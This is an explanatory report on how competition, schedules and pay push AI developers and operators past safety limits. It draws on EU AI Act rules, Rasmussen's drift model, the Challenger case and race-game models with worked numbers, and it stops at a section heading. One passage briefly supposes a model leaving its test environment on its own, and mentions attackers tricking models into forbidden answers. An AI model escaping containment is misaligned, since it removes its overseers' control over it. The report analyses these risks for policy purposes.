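# How the incentives of developers and operators push AI deployments past their safety limits

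## What is a safety limit on an AI system, and who can move it?

A safety limit is a stated condition under which people may train, release or use an AI system. For example, a company may have tested a self-driving car only on certain roads, forbidden some uses of a chatbot, or promised to hold a new model back until it passes a test. The companies that build and sell these systems set most of the limits, and they often earn more or finish sooner by going past them. This conflict is older than AI, and some of the most useful accounts of it concern ferries, chemical plants and a space shuttle.

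*How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, published by CEE Legal Matters, uses a hypothetical case to explain a point of European law. In the example, Microsoft forbids its customers to filter job applications with Copilot, its AI assistant, but someone in a company screens CVs with it anyway. The limit is a line in an acceptable-use policy, and the incentive to cross it is that nobody has to read the CVs. Nothing visibly goes wrong, and the company may not notice that it has crossed the limit.

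### Developers, operators and users

A developer trains an AI model and decides when and how to release it. An operator is a business, agency or person that uses the system in a product or task, and a user is a person who interacts with what the operator provides. In the Copilot case, Microsoft is the developer and the hiring company is the operator. One firm can be both, as when a developer sells its own chatbot directly to the public.

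The developer has the most power over limits. It chooses what to test and what to forbid, sets the conditions for release, and can change the model. An operator can usually narrow these limits (a bank can confine an assistant to questions about accounts) but has no authority to widen them. It also controls the conditions in its own workplace, including who checks the system's output and how long they have to do it. Users can change little beyond their own conduct. Lawmakers can set rules that bind developers, operators and users.

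Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, names three parties in its published guidance: itself, the operators who build on its programming interface, and end users. MacSparky's blog summary, *Claude's Constitution*, describes a hierarchy in which Anthropic lays the foundation, operators customise within bounds, and users keep certain protections that nobody can override. Anthropic's own document, also called *Claude's Constitution*, concedes that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour might not always match the text.

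### The main kinds of limit

A self-driving car's "operational design domain" is the set of conditions in which its automated driving should work, defined by road type, area, speed, weather and time of day. A robotaxi built for dry streets in one mapped district is outside its domain on a snowy motorway. Other AI systems have similar boundaries, even where nobody has written them down. If a developer has tested a diagnostic model only on adults, its accuracy on children is unknown. A developer can extend a system's domain by testing more widely, or announce a larger one without doing so.

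A system's intended purpose is the use its developer designed it for. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with the system, such as screening CVs. For a general-purpose assistant, the policy sets most of the limits, because an intended purpose like "help with office work" excludes almost nothing.

Some limits depend on what a model can do. A developer may promise that if tests show a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, it will delay the release until it has stronger safeguards against theft and misuse. Several leading developers publish such promises as safety frameworks. The ability that triggers the promise is called a capability threshold, and the developer normally tests whether a model has reached it.

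A requirement for human review limits when people can act on a system's output. Under European law, for example, police who run recorded footage through a biometric identification system may not make a decision with adverse legal effects for a person based solely on a match. A rule can require a reviewer, but the operator decides how many cases that reviewer must get through in an hour, and so whether the reviewer has time to examine each one properly.

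Containment is a safety limit that applies before release. A developer testing how well a model can break into computers may let it attack imitation servers on a network with no route to the internet. This limit protects outsiders, who generally cannot check whether the network is actually isolated.

### Where the EU AI Act draws the line

The European Union's AI Act writes several of these limits into law, in slightly different terms. In *Article 3*, the "provider" is roughly the developer, though the term also covers an organization that commissions a system and sells it under its own name. The "deployer" is what this report calls the operator. The Act uses "operator" more broadly, to cover providers, deployers, importers and distributors.

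The Act defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intends, including the context and conditions, as the provider specifies them in the instructions, the technical documentation and the "promotional or sales materials and statements". Under this definition, a developer that writes cautious instructions and then advertises a broader use has broadened the intended purpose.

The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A recruiter pasting CVs into an office assistant is a clearly foreseeable example. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, applies the idea in a new ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. Providers can fall under the ban without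 intending such images if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and reasonable safeguards are missing. Providers must also account for people who try to get around the safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of generating such images.

For "high-risk" systems, a class that includes tools for sorting job applicants, deployers have duties of their own. Under *Article 26*, in the European Commission's edition, they must:

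- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it;
- monitor the system, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months;
- tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at the workplace.

If a deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must also suspend use, even though it loses by doing so.

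Under *Article 25*, in the European Commission's edition, a deployer can also become a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one so that it remains high-risk, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The CV case falls under the change of purpose. Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry quoted by CEE Legal Matters, called the rule potentially a "massive time bomb" because companies might become providers without realising it. The danger is plausible, but it is hard to say how much unauthorised use by one employee would change a system's purpose.

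The original provider is then no longer the provider of that particular system. It must still help the new provider by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But this duty doesn't apply if the original provider had clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. As the article is worded, a developer can avoid the duty by putting a sentence in its terms, even if it does nothing to prevent the high-risk use. The hiring company would then have a provider's obligations without knowing the system as well as its original provider does.

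As of October 2026, neither article applies. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. The legislators attributed the postponement to late technical standards, delays in setting up national authorities, and the cost of complying without either. Other parts of the Act already apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* dates the first prohibitions to February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models to August 2025.

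The amendment also clarifies a grace period. If a provider has lawfully placed even one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the deadline, it may keep selling that type and model without meeting the new duties as long as the design stays the same. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The legislators wanted to spare existing products, but the rule also gives providers a reason to ship before the deadline and leave the design unchanged afterwards.

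### Breaking a limit, rewriting it, or weakening the test

Suppose a developer has promised to hold back any model that could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The developer breaks the limit if its tests show that a model has this ability and it still releases the model without the safeguards. It rewrites the limit if it changes the promise, for example by no longer counting help that a determined reader could piece together from books. It weakens the test if it gives the evaluators two days instead of six weeks, makes little effort to draw out the model's full ability, and records the result as below the threshold.

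Breaching a limit, rewriting it and weakening the test for it leave different evidence. Anyone who has the written rule and a record of the act that broke it can prove a breach. After a rewrite, outsiders can compare the two versions if the developer published the earlier one. A weakened test is the hardest to document because the rule stays the same and the system passes, so only someone who knows how the developer ran the test can tell that anything has changed.

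None of them proves bad faith. The EU rewrote its own rules to postpone them, but it did so openly and gave reasons. A developer may shorten a test because half of it measured nothing. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen pointed out that people at work practically never follow rules to the letter, and that civil servants can go on strike simply by doing so. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he therefore warned that after any accident, investigators will easily find someone who broke a formal rule by following established practice. A broken rule is evidence that incentives were at work only if something links the breach to a gain.

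An AI system can also end up outside its limits in two ways that belong to different subjects. Outsiders may attack it, by stealing the model or tricking it into giving forbidden answers. A model may also act on its own, for instance by leaving the environment in which its developer is testing it. In neither case has the developer or operator decided to exceed the limit. Incentives matter only indirectly, if someone skimped on safeguards to save money or time.

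### Rasmussen's model of drift

Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk for decades at Risø National Laboratory, explained in a 1997 paper how an organisation can move towards an accident while everyone in it does ordinary work. His model is a qualitative map on which each point is a way of doing the job, and three boundaries enclose the usable area. The organisation fails economically beyond the first boundary, the workload becomes unacceptable to staff beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third, which is called the boundary of acceptable performance.

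The argument then runs in steps.

1. Instructions never settle every detail, so people choose among many ways of reaching the same target. Conditions change daily and so do their choices. Rasmussen compared this variation to Brownian motion, the random jitter of molecules in a gas.
2. Management presses for efficiency, which pushes the work away from economic failure.
3. Staff look for easier ways to do the job, which pushes it away from overload.
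4. Both pressures point roughly towards the boundary of acceptable performance. Random variation supplies the experiments, the pressures favour the cheap and easy ones, and the result "will very likely be a systematic migration" towards that boundary.
5. If a crossing is irreversible, an accident may follow.

For an AI developer, the economic boundary would be the point at which money or customers run out, and the workload boundary would be the most hours its staff can bear. Suppose one team tests a model for six weeks before release. The next team takes five weeks, and nothing bad happens. Five weeks becomes normal, and the next proposed cut starts from there.

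Rasmussen argues that people mostly can't see where the safety limit is, so they don't know when to stop. His diagram has two safety boundaries, the real one and the one that people perceive, with an error margin around them. Hazardous systems usually have several layers of defence, so when one layer fails there is no visible effect and the lapse looks like a harmless saving. How far one person can safely go also depends on which defences other people have already weakened. Rasmussen traced this in the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. Extra equipment and excess loads had impaired the ship's stability, passenger numbers were too high, the berth differed from the one at Calais, and operations managers were pressing for time. Different people in different departments had made these decisions, and none of them knew the whole situation.

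Marais (2005) argued in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis*, an MIT doctoral thesis, that organisations measure performance over the short term but observe safety only indirectly and over the long term. A developer that saves a week on testing sees the gain in this month's schedule, but may not see any added risk for years, if ever.

Rasmussen was sceptical of the usual remedies. He thought that people tend to use up a wider margin, and that safety campaigns create a counter-pressure only while someone keeps pushing. He had more hope for making the boundary visible and letting people practise near it. Good tests help make the boundary visible for AI systems, so a developer that weakens its tests loses sight of the boundary as it moves towards it.

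Rasmussen's model describes how competitive pressure can move organisations towards their safety limits, but his paper doesn't estimate how often this happens. He cited court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl as demonstrations of this migration. All four cases ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often organisations under similar pressure stay within their limits. Chernobyl is also an odd example of commercial competition, because the Soviet state ran the reactor.

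Rasmussen's single line is also too simple for some systems. *Transgressing the boundaries*, a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, contrasts it with the work of David Woods, another safety researcher, who thinks of an envelope with several edges. Crossing any edge can cause an accident, much as an aircraft can fly too slowly, too fast or too high. A self-driving car's operational design domain looks more like Woods's envelope than a single line. In Woods's view, pressure to be faster and cheaper also makes a system brittle, so it performs badly as it nears an edge.

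### How deviance becomes normal

Rasmussen's map does not show what the people on it are thinking. The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered one explanation, which she called "normalization of deviance", the process by which departures from a norm become accepted practice inside an organisation.

Her case was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping between the segments of its booster rockets. Hours before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that cold could compromise the seals and advised against flying below 53°F (12°C). *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Hond, 2025) recounts that managers at Thiokol overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle lifted off at 36°F (2°C). NASA had known about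 the O-ring problem for some time. After each flight, engineers worked out what had gone wrong and fixed it, the shuttle kept coming back, and the agency came to regard the flaw as an acceptable risk.

Vaughan told Times Higher Education, in *Risk in the rules*, that she was drawn to the project by the belief that NASA had violated safety rules. She said that about halfway through a year with the commission's hearings, she realised she "had made a tremendous mistake". The records showed that NASA had consistently followed a clear decision procedure, but its idea of an acceptable result had changed. In the terms used above, this was closer to rewriting a limit than to breaking it, although nobody set out to rewrite it.

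The opposite picture is the manager as an "amoral calculator" who breaks a rule whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) gives the Ford Pinto as the famous example. Documents showed that Ford executives weighed the cost of redesigning the car against a monetary value for the lives that would be lost without the redesign. Ford kept producing the car after people had already died. Vaughan doubted that most misconduct looks like this. She cites a review by the criminologist Peter Grabosky, who found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only 2 of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies.

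That count deserves some caution, because public bodies don't operate for profit, and people who do weigh harm against money have good reason not to write it down. Normalization also doesn't explain everything that happened at NASA, since on the eve of the launch engineers set a minimum temperature for it and managers overruled them. Marais adds that the concept has significant limitations as a tool for assessing and managing risk.

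The distinction still matters for any remedy that works through punishment. A larger fine changes the calculation for a manager who is weighing harm against savings, but it does much less to influence one who sees no violation or never learned of the test result. The latter can happen when knowledge sits in separate silos and colleagues explain away unwelcome results, as Vaughan found in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, according to a 2005 summary by AHRQ PSNet. In the records, a calculated breach may appear as a memo listing the harm against the saving, whereas normalization appears as a series of waivers and exceptions, each a little larger than the last and each with a respectable reason.

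## Why would competing companies accept risks that none of them wants?

On Rasmussen's map, management steers work away from the boundary of economic failure. Rivals can bring that boundary closer, because a product that would sell well this year may be worth little once a competitor releases a better one. Each company in a market may therefore do better by hurrying, even if all of them would prefer a slower, safer pace. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when this happens.

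### Two firms and one prize

Suppose two firms are developing the same kind of AI system, and whoever finishes first wins a market worth 100. Each must decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to be Careful or Fast. A Fast firm skips some of its safety tests. The numbers are only illustrative:

- If both firms make the same choice, each wins half the time. A Fast firm beats a Careful one 80% of the time.
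- A Fast winner's system causes a disaster with probability 20%, a Careful winner's with probability 2%.
- A disaster destroys the prize and costs each firm a further 20, whichever of them caused it.

If both companies are Careful, each wins half the time and keeps the prize in 98% of those cases, which is worth 0.5 × 0.98 × 100 = 49 on average. Each also has a 2% chance of losing 20, which lowers the average by 0.4 to 48.6.

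If one firm goes Fast while the other stays Careful, the Fast firm wins 80% of the time and avoids disaster in 80% of its wins, so its expected prize is 64. The chance of a disaster is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.02, or 16.4%, which lowers each firm's expected payoff by 3.28. That leaves the Fast firm with 60.72. The Careful firm wins 20% of the time and has an expected prize of 19.6, which leaves it with 16.32.

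If both are Fast, each wins half the time again, and a fifth of those wins end in disaster. Each can expect 40 − 4 = 36.

| What one firm can expect | Rival is Careful | Rival is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| If it is Careful | 48.6 | 16.32 |
| If it is Fast | 60.72 | 36 |

A firm does better by going Fast whether its rival is Careful (60.72 versus 48.6) or Fast (36 versus 16.32). Both firms therefore go Fast and get 36 each, although they would have had 48.6 each if both had been Careful. Going Fast together also raises the risk of disaster from 2% to 20% and makes neither firm more likely to win. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when both firms judge the risk correctly and neither wants it.

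A firm facing a Fast rival has little influence over whether a disaster happens, because the rival will probably win anyway. The prospect of a disaster that hurts both firms therefore doesn't restrain it. Switching to Careful would lower the risk only from 20% to 16.4%, which would save the firm 0.72 in expected losses but lose it 20.4 in expected prize money.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this reasoning further for a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most mental work. It argues that the harm from a catastrophe falls on every player and so cancels out of each one's decision. In the two-firm example, the harm doesn't cancel completely, because a Careful winner is safer than a Fast one, but the remainder is too small to affect the decision.

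### Safety as a sliding scale

The best-known model of an AI race is by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which appeared in the journal AI & Society in 2016. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can choose any level of safety between none and complete. The model has these variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ. A large μ means that skill decides the race and that skipping precautions gains little.
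- s is the team's safety level, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- e is "enmity". A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to companies, points out that a firm may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster if being first brings only a modest advantage, or if the disaster would damage an economy the firm cares about. Enmity in the model can therefore reflect what a firm stands to gain or lose, without any hatred of its rival.

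In the first case, none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, where e is the enmity between teams, because the AI succeeds only with probability s whoever wins. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), and if this value is 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety. Adding teams or enmity lowers s.

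Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, and when they know everyone's. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Information adds danger here because teams can see when the race is close. If everyone's capability is public, the leader can choose a safety level of at most its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams. Above that level, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. With full enmity (e = 1), a leader who is ahead by 0.3 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3, and disaster follows 70% of the time.

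There are exceptions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when both enmity and μ (the importance of skill) are low. More teams can also reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

The result about information also depends on the extreme assumption that the slightest lead guarantees winning the race. In the model from *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), better performance raises the odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. Firms then compete less if they learn they are far apart, and cut corners if they learn they are close. The paper finds that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead nearly decides the race.

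The two-firm example is sensitive to the same assumption. If a Fast firm beat a Careful one only 60% of the time instead of 80%, it could expect 45.44 against a Careful rival, less than the 48.6 it would get by being Careful too. Against a Fast rival, it would also do slightly better by being Careful, with 36.64 instead of 36. Being Careful would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, and there would be no dilemma. Anyone who claims that competition forces companies to cut corners should therefore be able to say how much time that saves.

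Emery and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner's AI can do harm. A company that comes second may still have built something dangerous. If overall safety depends on everyone's precautions, each firm has a reason to rely on the others' efforts and skimp on its own, and the firms furthest behind tend to skimp most. Emery and colleagues found that, for plausible parameter values, the danger grows as overall safety depends more on the loser's precautions.

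### Races that last many rounds

Real developers release a model, see what their rivals do, and decide again. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which safe players pay a cost and move at speed 1, while unsafe players avoid the cost and move at a higher speed, s (unrelated to the safety level in Armstrong's model). Each round brings a small benefit to whoever is fastest, and the first to complete all the rounds takes a much larger prize. Unsafe players risk a setback that wipes out their earnings, and if they are caught, they earn nothing that round.

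In the model, some players always act safely, some never do, and others start safely and then copy their opponent's last move. Players imitate those who are doing well rather than calculating the best strategy. Unsafe practice can therefore spread without any of the "amoral calculators" whom Vaughan doubted were common.

If everyone plays unsafely, the prize arrives s times as fast but is often lost to a setback. When the prize is near and large, the players are better off all being safe if the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/s, but imitation favours safe play only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s). The 3 reflects how much more an unsafe player can win. An unsafe player gets the whole prize against a safe opponent and half against an unsafe one, while a safe player gets half against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one.

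If unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where all the players would be better off playing safe but unsafe play takes over. They argue that regulation helps only in this zone. Above 78% the players play safe anyway, and below 33% they gain more from speed than they lose through setbacks. When the prize is far off, the benefits of each round matter more and safe play generally does better, though under some conditions Han and colleagues would encourage risk-taking there too.

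The case for leaving racers alone below 33% is weaker than it looks, because Han and colleagues measure welfare as the average benefit across the players. That average leaves out anyone who is hurt without having entered the race. They report that their results hold when the racers share a setback among themselves, but this still doesn't count harm to outsiders.

Over many rounds, companies can also respond to each other's restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can speed up or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race if that risk is low and hold back if it is high. At intermediate levels, either pattern can sustain itself.

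The same three ranges appear in the two-firm example as the loss that a disaster inflicts on each firm rises from 20. Up to a loss of about 104, Fast is best whatever the rival does. Between about 104 and 567, each firm does best by matching its rival, so two Careful firms would stay Careful and two Fast firms would stay Fast. Above 567, Careful is always best. A loss of that size is more than five times the value of the prize, and a company can't lose more than it owns.

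Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, it can build a lead before its rival can respond. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, openness usually increases the danger. The results differ mostly because of how often the competitors choose. Teams that choose once can use information about a close race only to cut their precautions, but firms that choose repeatedly can also use it to check that a rival is still holding back.

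*Against racing to AGI* (2025) challenges the prisoner's dilemma model. It argues that advocates of racing, who picture the situation this way, overestimate what the winner would gain and overlook that their own racing makes opponents more likely to race as well. A firm can't provoke its rival with a single secret choice, but it can over several years, which makes going Fast less attractive than the table above suggests.

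### More firms, and fewer resources for each

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

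In their model, when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, the firms no longer expect to gain from achieving AGI. They expect it to do them more harm than good, but they race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that this is because a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well compete and hope to win. She and her co-authors think this may help explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the dangers of AI while spending billions on it. There are other possible explanations, including that these leaders sincerely believe their own company would handle AGI more safely than its rivals.

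In the two-firm example, something similar happens if a disaster costs each firm 300. When both are Fast, each has an expected prize of 40 and an expected loss of 60, for a net expected loss of 20. A firm that became Careful on its own would have a net expected loss of 29.6, because its rival would usually win and might still cause the disaster. Neither firm therefore has a reason to change alone, even though each could expect a net gain of 43 if both became Careful.

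A government might try to make such a race safer by limiting the computing power each company may use, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that this can make AGI more dangerous. In their model, a limit always delays AGI, but its effect on safety depends on how many firms are competing. Below the critical number, firms with more resources produce safer AGI, so a limit would reduce safety. Above that number, a limit would make AGI safer. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda prefers to limit the number of competitors and give those that remain enough support to pursue safety as well as capability.

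This advice would suit the largest existing companies, and it doesn't follow from every model. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) analyses players who compete by engaging in an unsafe activity, which threatens the survival of all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and each additional competitor makes the players less reckless. A regulator deciding whether to let two AI developers merge would first have to know which of these models is closer to the truth.

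These models show that rivalry can push companies to take more risk than they would choose together, and they identify the conditions that make this more likely. They don't show how often companies meet those conditions. Han and colleagues turned to theory because they lacked easy access to data about the AI race.

### Would buyers reward the safer firm?

The two-firm example assumes that the market pays the winner 100 no matter how it won. But customers usually care whether a product works, and they might pay less for a rushed one, which would change the firms' incentives.

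Suppose a Careful winner still receives 100 but a Fast winner's product is worth only V. Against a Careful rival, going Fast now brings 0.64 × V − 3.28. If V is under about 81, this is less than the 48.6 from being Careful, so a company with a Careful rival does best to be Careful too. Against a Fast rival, going Fast brings 0.4 × V − 4. If V is under about 51, this is less than the 16.32 from being Careful, so being Careful is best whatever the rival does.

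Buyers therefore have to discount a hasty product by about a fifth to make any difference. At a discount of 10%, a firm that goes Fast against a Careful rival still earns 54.32, more than the 48.6 each firm gets when both are Careful. At 30%, each firm does best by matching the other. Two Fast firms would get only 24 each, but a firm that expects its rival to rush still does better by rushing too. A credible promise from the rival to be careful could then be enough to make the firm choose Careful.

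How much buyers penalise a product for its faults depends on who suffers from them and how quickly. If a coding assistant deletes a customer's files or a bookkeeping tool gets the tax wrong, the buyer suffers directly and can switch to another supplier, so competition favours safety. A bank choosing an assistant for its customers can ask for test results before it signs, and a developer that can't provide them loses the sale.

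Many other harms fall on people who didn't buy anything. When a company uses a system to screen CVs, a good applicant whom the system wrongly rejects suffers most of the harm. The company can still fill the post and may never learn of the mistake. When a fraudster uses a chatbot to write messages, the person who loses money isn't the chatbot's customer. Economists call such harms externalities, because they fall on people other than those who decide to take the risk. Where most of the harm is external, a hasty product may be worth the full 100 to its buyers, or even more if the missing safeguards would have blocked some of their requests.

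Buyers also find it hard to put a price on the risk of rare disasters. A system with a small chance of causing a catastrophe can work perfectly for months and look just like a safer one. Buyers would suffer in a catastrophe along with everyone else, but a single customer who pays extra for the safer product barely changes the risk. The careful developer also has to convince customers that it ran the additional tests, because using the product doesn't reveal this.

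Companies have their own reasons to give such risks little weight. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that for many developers of frontier AI, falling behind competitors is probably the most salient threat to survival, since liability for an extreme event is rare and uncertain. Fines, lawsuits and insurance might change this by making the responsible company pay for harm to outsiders. Without such measures, markets will probably reward reliability much more than protecting outsiders.

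### How people behaved in an experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave when they face a choice like the one in these models. They recruited people online and paired them to play companies in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

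The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2. But a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds they had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The main analysis covers 338 participants.

The researchers registered two hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it didn't.

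The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first participants behaved. Its members chose Unsafe more often, about 64% of the time. The difference was statistically significant in a direct comparison, but the groups also differed in other ways. About 69% of the players in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference in choices was no longer significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk.

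The scoring may partly explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move is enough to win the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, that move carries only a 10% risk of a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns that they hadn't predicted. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the most detailed regressions the coefficient is about 0.6, which means that an opponent's Unsafe move nearly doubled the odds that a player who had just been Safe would choose Unsafe next. In the type of regression that the researchers had registered in advance, the coefficient is only 0.28, with a p-value of 0.057. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers commonly require less than 0.05.)

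The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe behaviour is weaker than the paper's title suggests. One detailed regression links being behind to more Unsafe play with a p-value of 0.048, but the p-value is 0.113 in another that leaves out each player's first move. Both results are for rounds after both players had played Safe. For a player who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates instead link being ahead to more Unsafe play. The simpler regressions also link being ahead to more Unsafe play, although their estimates aren't significant at the 0.05 level.

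The finding about copying is more convincing and fits the conditional players in the models, but it too came from an exploratory search. The researchers warn that the finding doesn't prove that one player's move caused the next, since both moves depend on what happened earlier in the race.

The experiment also leaves open the main question about competition, which is whether it makes people impose risks on others. Every participant had a rival, so we can't compare their behavior with that of people who had none. The setback also fell only on the player who had taken the risk, whereas a disaster in the two-firm example hurts the other firm too, and many harms from real AI systems fall on outsiders. To answer the question, researchers would need to compare players with and without a rival, and let someone else bear the loss.

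## What do schedules, pay and promotion do to safety decisions inside a company?

The race models treat each company as a single player with one set of gains and losses. But the people who decide whether to finish a test before a launch usually have different things at stake from the shareholders. A company can therefore rush a launch even when it has no rival and rushing is bad for the company.

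### Paying for the part of the job that is easy to measure

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) examines how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks when some are easier to measure than others. Anyone can check whether a team launched its product on 1 June. It is much harder to tell how thoroughly the team looked for dangerous behaviour beforehand, because a careless search and a careful one can both find nothing. If the employer rewards launching on time, people spend more of their limited hours on the launch and fewer on testing, and a bigger reward shifts more hours.

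In the simplest version of the model, the employer can measure only one of two tasks. It pays a salary plus a reward, α, for each unit of the measured work. Let B₁ be the value to the employer of an extra unit of measured work, B₂ the value of an extra unit of unmeasured work, and k the amount of unmeasured work that the employee drops for each extra unit of measured work. If the measurement is exact, the best reward is

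α = B₁ − kB₂

Suppose an extra unit of shipping work is worth $100 to the company and displaces half a unit of testing. If testing is worth $80 a unit, the best reward for that unit of shipping work is 100 − 0.5 × 80 = $60. If testing is worth $200 a unit, the best reward is zero, and the company does better with a flat salary than with any bonus for shipping. If employees dislike uncertain pay, a noisy measure of shipping work lowers the best reward further.

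A flat salary can work in this model because Holmström and Milgrom assume that people do a certain amount of work without a bonus, for instance out of pride in it. They also considered giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. An AI developer with a separate safety team roughly follows this plan. But if the launch team's managers can overrule the safety team, the managers' bonuses still affect the decision.

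### A manager with a bonus to lose

In an invented case, a manager can launch a product now or wait a week for a test to finish. The delay would cost the company $200,000 and remove a 1% risk of a $50 million loss. The manager would lose a $100,000 bonus by waiting, but would run a 1% risk of losing a job worth $500,000 by launching now.

| Expected cost | Launch now | Wait a week |
|---|---|---|
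| To the company | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| To the manager | $5,000 | $100,000 |

Because the manager bears half the cost of a delay but only a hundredth of the cost of a disaster, they would be $95,000 better off launching. They launch, even though the company would be $300,000 better off waiting.

Harsher punishment barely helps when the chance of disaster is only 1%. A rule that takes back the manager's $100,000 bonus after a disaster adds $1,000 to the manager's expected cost. For the fear of dismissal alone to outweigh the bonus, the job would have to be worth $10 million to the manager.

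Paying the same bonus for a launch in either week would work better, because the manager would lose nothing by waiting. But the manager would also have no reason to avoid pointless delays. A safety reviewer whom the company blames for disasters but never for lost time is similarly biased towards delay. If the test would remove only a 0.1% risk, the expected saving would be $50,000 and the company should launch without it, but the reviewer would still do best to insist on the test.

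Promotion can increase the risk over the years. A manager who launches early ten times, with a 1% risk each time, has about a 90% chance of a clean record. To senior managers, this looks like good judgement, and a colleague who waited has less to show. A company that promotes people for successful launches will therefore give some senior posts to people who took risks and were lucky. They may sincerely believe that the risks were small, as NASA's engineers came to believe about the O-rings.

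In *Why I Quit Google to Work for Myself* (2018), the software engineer Michael Lynch described how seeking promotion changed his daily work. After a promotion committee turned him down because he couldn't show the impact of his maintenance work, he began asking whether each task would help his case. He stopped fixing bugs unless they threatened his project's launch. This is one engineer's account, and it concerns code quality, but anyone seeking promotion has the same difficulty showing the impact of tests that find nothing.

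### What is known about pay at AI companies

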